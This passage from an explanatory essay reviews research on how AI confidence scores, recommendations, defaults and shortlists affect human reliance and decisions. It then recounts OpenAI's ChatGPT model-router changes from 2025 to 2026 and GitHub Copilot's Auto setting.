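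Some participants saw a neural network's original probabilities and others saw calibrated ones. Calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but it hardly affected how closely people's actions followed the predictions. The original errors were fairly small, so people may have had little to notice.

A third group saw calibrated probabilities with an adjustment from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people give too little weight to high probabilities and too much to low ones. The weight they give to a probability p is

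w(p) = p^g ÷ (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

where g is about 0.71 for Americans. A displayed 82% then carries a weight of only about 70%, while a displayed 10% carries a weight of about 17%. For people to give a true 82% its full weight, the tool would have to display about 92%. Nizri and colleagues used an approximation that would display 96%.

The adjustment made people's actions follow the predictions more closely than calibration alone did, a statistically significant difference in both experiments. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the original, calibrated and adjusted versions. Nizri and colleagues do not report whether people made better decisions, and following a prediction more closely is not always better. However, Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that showing an AI as more confident than it was could make people's final decisions more accurate.

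A defender of displaying 92% when the true figure is 82% could argue that it is honest because a score exists to guide a decision, and a reader who underweights 92% acts as she would if she gave 82% its proper weight. On this view, showing her the unadjusted 82% would be misleading.

This defence depends on people misreading the number. But researchers estimate the weights from people's choices between risky options, and a cautious choice may come from a dislike of risk, not a misunderstanding. If the owner thinks 82% is too low for a contract that could ruin her, she has understood the score. Showing her 92% instead would override her judgement without telling her.

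The adjusted number is also wrong for every other use. The firm requires no lawyer for reviews scored 80% or above, so a review with a true chance of 70% would be shown as about 82% and no lawyer would have to check it. An auditor who compared scores with outcomes would conclude that the tool was overconfident. The value 0.71 is an average, so the same adjustment would mislead people who already take probabilities at face value. A tool could avoid the deception by disclosing the adjustment, but readers might then discount the higher number and cancel its effect.

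### How a score changes people's confidence in themselves

To use a score well, people have to compare it with how likely they are to be right on their own. This matters because people who are surer of themselves less often adopt advice that conflicts with their own judgment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of self-confidence lowered the odds of adopting such advice by about 42%.

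*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a randomized experiment in which people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence that the AI displayed. This effect could persist after the AI was gone. For most people, it made their self-confidence a worse guide to their accuracy, which was associated with poorer judgment about when to rely on the AI.

Suppose the firm's lawyer is right about 70% of the time on penalty clauses and knows it. After months of seeing an AI display 95% confidence, he might start to feel 90% sure of his own readings. He would then check fewer of them, including those he made without the AI. Measuring how often he accepts the AI's findings would not reveal this harm.

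### Why calibrated scores can fail a rational person

Poor scores or human error could explain all the failures so far. But in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that for decisions with two options, such as accepting or rejecting a finding, a perfectly calibrated score can prevent even a rational person from making the best decisions. They define a rational person as someone who never becomes less willing to accept when the AI's score or their own confidence rises and everything else stays the same.

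Their proof includes a small example, which works with these numbers. The lawyer judges 600 findings and notes his own confidence in each before he sees the AI's score. The findings fall into six groups of 100, and the table shows how many in each group are right.

| Lawyer's own confidence | AI's score 40% | AI's score 50% | AI's score 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | no cases | no cases |
| Medium | 20 | 80 | no cases |
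| High | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. For example, 100 of the 200 findings it scored at 50% are right. The lawyer is also right more often when he is more confident, with 20% of his low-confidence findings, 50% of his medium ones and 60% of his high ones being right.

The best policy is to accept the three groups in which 80 findings are right and reject the other three, which would make the lawyer right 80% of the time. But he would have to accept findings scored 50% when his own confidence is medium and reject findings with the same score when his confidence is high, which a rational person, as defined here, would never do. The best a rational lawyer can do is accept all his high-confidence findings and the medium-confidence ones scored 50%, which makes him right 70% of the time.

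Calibration allows this because it only constrains the average. Of the findings scored 50%, one half is right 80% of the time and the other half 20%, which averages to 50%. The example is artificial, but if even one pair of groups is in the wrong order, every rational policy falls short of the best one.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a condition called human-alignment that rules this out. If both the AI's score and the person's own confidence are at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the prediction must be right at least as often in the first group. When this condition holds, some rational policy is also the best one, and when it holds approximately, the possible loss is small. The largest violation is called the maximum alignment error, and in the example it is 0.60 (0.80 minus 0.20).

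A tool can achieve alignment by calibrating its scores separately for each level of the person's confidence. It would ask the lawyer how sure he was, then show 80% for the medium-confidence findings that it used to score 50%, and 20% for the high-confidence ones. He could then accept everything above 50% and be right 80% of the time.

This needs more data than ordinary calibration because the firm must collect enough outcomes at each level of confidence. Three levels would require about three times as many marked cases. The scores would also depend on the person, so two lawyers could see different scores for the same finding.

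### Testing alignment with people

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for the problem in existing data on 471 people who judged paintings, sarcasm, incomes and photographs of cities. People did better with the AI's scores than without them on all four tasks, but they beat the AI working alone only on the city photographs, where alignment was best. The four tasks can differ in many other ways, and the researchers advised caution.

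Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez followed this with an experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). They recruited 703 people, 302 of them only to supply data for recalibrating the scores. The rest played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red. The player then saw the AI's probability of red and could change the guess.

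Three groups used the same AI, designed to be perfectly calibrated. The researchers varied the alignment by changing which cards the players saw. One group saw a fair sample. A second tended to see too many red cards when the AI's score was too low. The third tended to see too many red cards when the score was too high, so the players' own impressions erred in the same direction as the AI's score. A fourth group saw cards selected like the third group's, but the researchers had realigned the scores.

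| Group | Maximum alignment error | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Too many reds when the score was too low | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Too many reds when the score was too high | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| The same cards with realigned scores | 0.12 | 0.033 |

When their first guesses were wrong, players in the first two groups switched to the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the third. The third group's AI had the worst alignment but the lowest measured calibration error, so a company that checked only calibration would have picked the AI that helped people least.

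The 15-point difference probably overstates what better scores could achieve, because the groups also saw different cards. Comparing the third and fourth groups is fairer, since only the scores differed. Realignment raised the share of best final guesses by about two points, whether the first guess had been right or wrong, though the evidence was weak when it had been wrong. The realigned scores still had more than half of the original alignment error, so a more thorough correction might do better.

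The theorem doesn't explain the 15 points either. The best accuracy a rational player could have reached was almost the same in every group, but actual accuracy differed more. Misalignment seems to have made the scores harder to use, in addition to limiting the best possible accuracy.

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) offers a possible reason. Suppose a person has four levels of confidence and the AI can show 100 scores. Without alignment, the person may have to learn what to do in each of the 400 combinations separately. With perfect alignment, they need to learn only one threshold for each of their four confidence levels, and accept whatever scores above it. The paper proves that the losses during learning then need not grow with the number of possible scores.

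In tests on data from two earlier experiments, including the card game, an algorithm could learn faster by assuming perfect alignment, even when alignment was imperfect. But the algorithm found out the right answer every time, and people may not learn in the same way.

### When a displayed score helps

A score on each finding is worth displaying only if it separates right findings from wrong ones and the lawyer does better than the AI on the low-scoring ones. When the firm tests this on old contracts, it should ask the lawyer to note his own view before he sees the scores, to see whether they improve his decisions or only change them.

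Feedback is harder to provide because a lawyer seldom learns the outcome of a decision, while participants in the income and card experiments learned every outcome. Yet Rechkemmer and Yin found in 2022 that the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of an AI's advice more than its stated confidence did. The firm could let the lawyer practise on old reviews whose errors it already knows, much as Behzad and colleagues gave participants ten practice cases.

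Nearly all of this evidence is about scores for answers or predictions, not for the choice of an AI. If a low score led the owner to reject the recommended model, the one she picked instead would probably be no better. She would be like the people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, who relied on the AI more when its score was higher but whose accuracy stayed the same.

A predicted success rate could be more useful for deciding how much of the review a lawyer should check. The lawyer can read the contract and may have information about the supplier that the tool lacks, so work with a low score would go to someone who can improve it.

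## How a recommendation changes what people choose

A tool can influence the owner's choice without showing her a score. If it lists Models A, B and C and labels Model B "recommended", she can still pick A or C, but several things make her less likely to.

### Why people accept suggestions they could refuse

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first information one gets and revise too little afterwards. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested it with AI summaries of customer reviews, like those on Amazon. They asked 278 people to rate four products as possible purchases for a friend. Everyone read the product description first. Some then saw an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and others saw the reviews before the summary. The summaries and reviews came in favourable and unfavourable versions. Participants rated the product again after the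 summary and after the reviews.

A summary shown before the reviews moved people's opinions toward the summary by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with only about 0.4 when it was shown after them. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came before or after the summary, so they could correct a first impression from the summary.

Participants often didn't notice the summary's influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary even though the summary had changed their rating more. The opposite happened in only about 5% of cases. But participants were ranking helpfulness, which isn't quite the same as influence, and the summaries were more one-sided than real ones.

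A "recommended" label usually appears with the menu, before the owner has compared the models. Showing it after a table of each model's predicted success and cost would probably weaken its influence. None of the experiments described here asked people to choose an AI, so applying their results to her choice of model, here and below, is inference.

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a company that had begun to enrol new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out. Far more employees joined. Many also kept the savings rate and fund the company had preselected, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. People may leave a default alone because changing it takes effort, or because they assume that someone who knows more has chosen it for them. They could leave an "Auto" setting, or a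 menu that opens with Model B already selected, unchanged for the same reasons.

Accepting a suggestion also saves work. This is often sensible, since a better model may not help the owner enough to justify ten minutes spent comparing models. But people may also stop checking and miss things they would otherwise have noticed, and a better tool can make this worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

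Finally, people may fear blame. If the owner's employee accepts Model B and the review misses a penalty clause, he can say he followed the tool, whereas if he picked Model C he has to explain why. So he might accept Model B even when he thinks Model C is better. Fear of blame can have the opposite effect in a profession that distrusts AI, where a lawyer may worry more about having relied on a machine. The experiments below can't show how strong either effect is, because most of their participants were anonymous and didn't have to justify their choices to anyone.

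### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice while giving too little weight to evidence that it is wrong. Experts have it too. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when they were given wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. More experienced radiologists were less affected but still did worse than usual.

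Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. People reject good advice because it comes from software, especially after seeing the software make a mistake, and so under-rely on it. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing an AI's advice were less likely to use the advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

### Better with advice, but bad at judging it

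People can make both mistakes in the same sitting, as an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* shows. Its 27 participants, all master's students, solved visual puzzles by picking the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. They first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's and again after seeing an explanation.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
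|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The recommendation raised accuracy by almost 13 points. But participants read on screen that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so anyone who believed this could have expected to do much better by copying every answer. The explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

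The 76% makes participants' reliance on the AI look worse than it was. It is a rough blend of two models' scores, 87.9% on a standard test and 62.5% on 16 puzzles. The study also gives results for 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The AI's mistakes are more common among disagreements, and the percentages imply that it was right in only 108 of these cases, or 52%. Participants switched to the AI's answer 65% of the time when it was right, and gave the right answer 34% of the time when the AI was wrong. Combined, these rates mean participants were right in 50% of the cases, so the averages in the table probably come from the same cases.

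If so, copying the AI every time would have raised accuracy only to 52%. But two different answers can't both be right, so someone who always knew which one to trust would have been right in 89% of cases (the AI's 52% plus their own 37%). More trust in the AI would hardly have helped these participants, who lacked a way to tell when it was right.

Explanations helped in another of the study's experiments, where 80 students answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 60% of the questions. Students who saw only its answer got 48.5% right, while those who also read its explanation got 72.5%. A reader can check each step of an argument about a logic question, but a label such as "recommended because it is strong on long legal documents" gives the owner nothing similar to check.

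### When people and AI do better together

Unless the person improves the decision, a tool that recommends is no better than one that decides by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

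People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which one that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one study, which used the same design for both, illustrate the difference:

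| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

In October 2026 the same researchers published a version limited to generative AI, such as language models. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers. The pattern was the same in an almost entirely new set of studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with an AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

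That second figure is based on less than a tenth of the comparisons. It may also exaggerate the loss, because taking the better of two measured scores each time favours scores that were high by chance. The new analysis found larger gains when the AI gave explanations, and when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. Both findings are only correlations, and the one about explanations differs from the 2024 result.

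When the owner chooses a model, she is probably more like the people who judged hotel reviews than the people who identified birds. She has tried few models, so overruling a good router would often make the result worse. But many routers are not good, and commercial ones did worse than a weighted coin toss in the test described earlier. Dividing the work might suit her better than giving her a veto, because she knows what a missed penalty clause would cost and the router has records of how each model performed.

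### Judging first and seeing advice second

One way to reduce automation bias is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of it with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

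In the first version, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's and could then change it. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these versions with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with a condition that had no AI.

| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
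|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Immediate suggestion | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing people to think (cognitive forcing) made them more resistant to wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. It barely changed overall accuracy. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the table implies that cognitive forcing lowered accuracy by about five points on the questions the AI got right. Whether it is worthwhile depends on which mistakes do more harm.

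Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but their evidence only partly supports this. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. However, average ratings for liking and trust did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and the immediate ones. The only significant difference was in complexity, which participants rated at 2.95 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 2.64 for the immediate ones. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from the forcing designs, so a company that tests such a design on its own engineers may overestimate how much it helps everyone else.

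A tool could ask the owner to pick a model before it reveals the recommended one. She would probably choose by price or a familiar name, and that first choice could then sway her final decision, just as a recommendation can. It would be more useful to ask how much a missed clause could cost her, because she can answer that and the tool can use the answer. A 30-second delay might be tolerable for a forty-page contract, but not for each of fifty short requests a day.

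### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes leaving out the recommendation. In this approach, which he calls evaluative AI, the software may rule out unlikely options. The person then decides which remaining options to examine, and the software provides evidence for and against each. For example, a doctor who suspected pneumonia could ask for the evidence for and against it, but the software would not recommend a diagnosis.

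Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels, also without the answer.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
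|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| The evidence alone | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% |

The third group made slightly better judgements overall and took no longer. However, the researchers had chosen the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favours people who resist its advice. Compared with the first group, the third avoided about 21 in every 100 of the AI's errors but lost about 7 in every 100 of its right answers. If those rates stayed the same with a better AI, the display would cause more errors than it prevented once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time.

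Evidence can also mislead. For one house, nearly everything pointed to a medium price and participants followed it, but the price was high.

A second test found no benefit. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) had 375 people in Germany estimate how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. One of the five groups, the evaluative group, could click buttons to see the evidence for and against. On average, its estimates were the worst and those of the group that saw only a recommendation were the best, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Only 63% of the evaluative group opened the evidence for every case, and four cases per person is very few for measuring accuracy.

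In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme, such as a type of animal, was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Recommendations did not significantly change accuracy, but people who saw them needed less evidence before they said that a theme was there. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people with no AI. They took 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for people who saw only a recommendation.

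A lower standard of evidence changes which mistakes people make, so it can matter even when the number of mistakes stays the same. A lawyer who accepts the AI's findings on weaker evidence will miss fewer real problems but raise more false ones with the supplier. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at it, but the recommendations lowered their standard as much as other participants'.

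The tool could show the owner the table of predicted success and cost suggested earlier, with the word "recommended" removed. Miller intended his approach for fairly important decisions that don't come up often. It fits a major supply contract much better than routine requests, for which few people would read the evidence.

### A shortlist

A tool can also narrow the options and leave the final choice to the person. The best-studied method is conformal prediction, which builds a shortlist that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, say 95%. Suppose the tool has 99 old cases with known answers. For each case, it records the probability the AI gave to the right answer. It then sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 95th as its cut-off. For a new case, it lists every option with at least that probability. If new cases resemble the old ones, the list will contain the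 right answer about 95% of the time. The list may have only one option for an easy case and many for a hard one.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, had 2,751 people identify what was in photographs using a tool that listed possible answers. The strict version required participants to choose from the list, while the lenient version encouraged them to but let them give another answer. Participants were more accurate with the strict version, which surprised the researchers.

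*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) describes a likely reason. In the lenient version, people gave a wrong answer when the right one was on the list more often than they found the right answer when it was missing. Choosing an answer outside the list therefore led to few right answers. Some of those wrong answers were probably on the list too, so the strict version wouldn't have prevented them.

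The restriction can cause errors, because someone who would have recognised the object alone can't give the right answer if it isn't on the list. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents a way to keep such errors below a limit that the operator sets, but reports that a lower limit can also mean lower average accuracy.

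Shortlists can also help people do better than both unaided people and the AI alone, which most combinations of people and AI do not. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. Players who chose from moves the AI had narrowed down did about 30% better than players on their own. They also did over 2% better than the AI playing alone, even though the AI was much better than unaided players.

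The tool might show the owner three of the twenty models without marking any as best. This would be safer than a shortlist of answers, since several models could probably review her contract equally well. But she can't see which of the three will read clause 14 correctly, whereas people in the photograph experiment could look at the picture and see which label fitted. A shortlist of models that differ only in quality therefore leaves her guessing. It would be more useful if the models differed in things she can judge, such as price, speed or where the provider stores her contract. There is also a better case for letting her choose a model outside the list than there was with the photographs, because she might know something that rules out the whole list, such as a client's ban on a certain provider.

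### Letting people adjust the result

Adjustable advice is a recommendation that people can change. In 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people were much more willing to rely on an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. How much they could modify the forecasts made little difference, so participants seemed to want some control but not necessarily a lot.

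Letting people slightly adjust an algorithm's output could reduce algorithm aversion, which helps most when the algorithm forecasts better than the person. But if a slight adjustment is enough to make users accept a tool, a provider could easily manipulate them by adding a slider that hardly affects which model runs.

When choosing a model, the owner would most naturally adjust the weight on cost, which she could set by entering what a successful contract review is worth to her. It is easier for her to correct an assumption about her own business than a forecast of how well a model will read a contract. The tool should also show when a change doesn't affect the recommendation, so that she doesn't assume the control had an effect.

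### Learning and skill

A recommendation can improve one decision and still leave the person worse at making the next. Kornowicz summarises a 2022 experiment in which Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina gave people an AI's explanation without its recommendation. Participants made better decisions and learned more about the subject. In Benk and Miller's experiment, every group got better at telling whether a theme was present, but the group that explored evidence without a recommendation improved most.

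Participants in Kornowicz's study described how they had made their estimates. Those without an AI mentioned an average of about three characteristics of the people they were judging, such as age or education, while those with an AI mentioned an average of 1.6 to 2. This suggests that participants with an AI paid less attention to the case itself, though they may have left out details because they also had the AI to write about.

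These effects were measured in short sessions. Benk and Miller's participants practised on ten puzzles and took a test on ten more in about 35 minutes. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2026 estimates do not show how working with AI affects learning or skill over longer periods.

The owner may not lose much if she never learns to pick models, since the available models keep changing. Knowing how to recognise a bad contract review is more valuable, and she needs that skill whichever model she uses. But if a tool always sends her contracts to Model B, she can't compare its reviews with another model's. She would learn more about both the models and the reviews if she occasionally read two reviews of the same contract side by side, marked the problems she found in each, and only then saw which model the tool would have recommended.

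## What happened when providers chose the model for their users

The experiments on recommendations used houses, meals and photographs, so the evidence about choosing an AI comes from two products that made the choice for real customers. OpenAI replaced most of ChatGPT's model menu with a router in August 2025, brought back some choices within days, and removed the router for free users four months later. GitHub, by contrast, made Copilot's optional "Auto" setting mandatory for some users. Neither company published a controlled comparison, so the evidence consists of announcements, complaints and a few usage figures.

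### ChatGPT's router and its first week

In the summer of 2025, a paying ChatGPT user could choose among GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3 and o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The names gave little help, since OpenAI considered o3 its most intelligent model even though it had the lowest number. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the menu a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*).

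On August 7, GPT-5 became the default for all logged-in users. It combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model that worked through problems before answering, and a router that picked between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router's choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Paying users could still select the reasoning model themselves, but OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, o3 and the other older models.

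OpenAI kept training the router on how people behaved, including when they switched models themselves. Each manual switch was a sign that the router might have chosen badly, so the menu was useful even to people who never opened it, and a product without a menu lacks that evidence.

The router failed on its first day. Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" was out of action for part of the day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). When a router breaks, everyone who depends on it may get the wrong model, and few of them can tell why the answers got worse, whereas people who choose from a menu can try another model if one stops working properly. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces the rest of the post, in which Altman promised to change the point at which the router switched models, make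 reasoning easier to request, and let Plus subscribers go back to GPT-4o.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the complaints. Some people had lost a model their work relied on, or believed the router was sending them to cheaper models. Others missed GPT-4o's personality. One Reddit post accusing OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch" got 10,000 upvotes. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so posts like this show that some people were very unhappy, but not how many people felt that way.

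The complaints are also hard to attribute to automatic choice alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It introduced the router, withdrew the old models without warning and, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, sharply cut the number of reasoning requests that paying customers could make. Someone who missed GPT-4o would have been just as upset if OpenAI had kept the model menu and removed only that model.

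The suspicion about cheaper models was a complaint about the router itself, and outsiders couldn't check it. Even specialists were guessing how the router worked. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman he believed, but couldn't confirm, that it sometimes sent parts of one request to different models, which could produce contradictory answers.

By August 12, users could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". All paying users could use GPT-4o again and turn on a longer list of older models. OpenAI raised the limit on manual reasoning requests to 3,000 a week for Plus subscribers, though it still expected most people to want Auto. A subscriber who turned on every option now had at least eight entries to choose from, more than before OpenAI introduced the router to simplify the menu.

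### How many people had used the stronger models

Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025) reproduces the figures Altman gave on August 10 for the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day.

| | Before GPT-5 | Just after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus subscribers | 7% | 24% |

Willison comments that the figures show how few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o. This is the episode's best evidence in favor of routers, because ChatGPT Plus subscribers were paying for access to stronger models and 93% of them didn't use one on a typical day.

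The daily share among subscribers would also have been about 7% if every subscriber had used a reasoning model once a fortnight, so the figure doesn't show that 93% had never tried one. The figure for free users is harder to explain by occasional use. A daily share below 1% means that the average free user used a reasoning model on fewer than one day in a hundred, so many had probably never used one.

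The increase may also have had causes other than the router. People try new products in the days after a launch, and some of the 24% will have selected "Thinking" by hand. The figures don't show that the extra reasoning improved anyone's answers. Routers often choose badly, as the tests described earlier found, and many questions don't need a stronger model.

Critics can point to the same table. The 7% of Plus subscribers who used a reasoning model on a typical day before the launch were already getting what they wanted from the menu. Any of them who had built a routine around o3 lost a useful model and got a less predictable replacement. After the launch, another 17% of subscribers used a reasoning model on a typical day. But these numbers don't settle the dispute, because a small improvement to a casual question may matter less than the loss of a model that someone used for work every day.

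OpenAI could have served both groups with a menu that defaulted to "Auto" and still listed o3. This would have chosen a model for people who never changed the setting while letting everyone else keep the options they had. OpenAI adopted roughly this design within a week.

### "To maximize choice"

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its Free plan and Go, its cheapest paid plan, to the reasoning model. After that, they got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu of tools. OpenAI said in its release notes that the change was "to maximize choice".

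If the owner of the small firm had pasted her supply contract into a free account in November, the router might have classified the task as hard and used the reasoning model. In January, she would have got the fast model unless she knew to ask for the reasoning model.

The official explanation is weak. According to the same note, free users could "still" choose reasoning, which suggests that the manual option already existed. The change removed the automatic option and added nothing. It did give people more control in one respect, since the software no longer overrode their use of the fast model. But an on/off switch for the router would have achieved this without taking the router away from people who liked it.

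The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives other reasons for the rollback, citing a report in WIRED. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Sending more requests to them also cost more. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, people on the Free and Go plans preferred the ordinary chat. It kept the router for the more expensive Plus and Pro plans and said it might bring it back for free users once the technology had improved.

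Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the change as a cost-saving measure that depended on users not noticing. Keeping the router for subscribers fits that reading, since their fees help pay for the reasoning model. It also fits the possibility that subscribers ask harder questions and don't mind waiting.

People who leave when an answer is slow really do prefer faster ones, but they may be making a mistake, because people often don't find out that a fast answer was wrong. Daily visits measure whether people come back to ChatGPT, not whether it helped them.

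Most free users probably stayed with the fast model, because defaults strongly affect what people use. The share who used reasoning each day may have fallen back towards 1%, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the figure.

### From model names to thinking time

In September 2025, OpenAI also let paying users choose how long its reasoning model thought. "Extended" kept the thinking time Plus subscribers already had, and "Standard" shortened it. OpenAI made Standard the default, so users who didn't change the setting got less thinking time than before.

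Even a manual setting can change without the user's knowledge. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for its Standard setting, saying that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened Extended by mistake and took 25 days to fix it. During that time, people who had chosen Extended got less thinking than they had asked for, under the same label. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, from March 2026 subscribers who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got a smaller model that they could not select from the menu.

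OpenAI removed GPT-4o in February 2026, only six months after bringing it back, and gave about two weeks' notice. Platformer had argued after the launch that people needed at least several months to move from one model to another. OpenAI has since said it will generally keep a model in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing its successor.

In June 2026, OpenAI replaced the names in the menu with levels such as "Instant", "Medium" and "High". Plus and Pro subscribers could choose whether Instant should switch to Medium automatically when a question seemed to need it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from about that time, adds that automatic switches didn't count towards a subscriber's limit on manual reasoning requests. Anyone who turned off automatic switching therefore gave up some reasoning beyond that limit.

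OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* sets out the controls as they stood in October 2026:

| Plan | Levels the user can choose |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | Instant, or a "Think" button for harder questions |
| Plus | Instant, Medium, High |
| Pro | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro |
| Business and Enterprise | The same as Pro, unless an administrator restricts them |

Business customers using Instant can still let the software switch to longer thinking for questions that appear to need it. Plus and Pro subscribers no longer have this setting on the web, and OpenAI's help page directs them to the menu instead. Fourteen months after introducing a router because its menu was confusing, OpenAI was again asking most of its paying users to choose for themselves.

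The new menu is easier to understand than the old one. When a subscriber selects GPT-6, the same model provides every level from Instant to Extra High, so the subscriber is mainly choosing how long to wait. The owner can judge whether her contract is worth a longer wait. The names "GPT-4o" and "o3" would not have helped her choose. She still can't tell whether High would find more bad clauses than Medium.

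Free users have less choice than the "Think" button suggests. It makes Luna, the smaller model they already use, think for longer, but it doesn't switch them to Sol, the stronger model. They would have to pay for a subscription to get Sol, and neither a better router nor a better menu would change that.

### GitHub Copilot

GitHub introduced Auto in Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software, as an option in a menu alongside specific models. When it made Auto available on every Copilot plan there, GitHub explained that the tool chose a model based on which ones were available at that moment. Auto did not yet consider the difficulty of the task. It gave programmers a good model with spare capacity, which they might have mistaken for the best model for the job.

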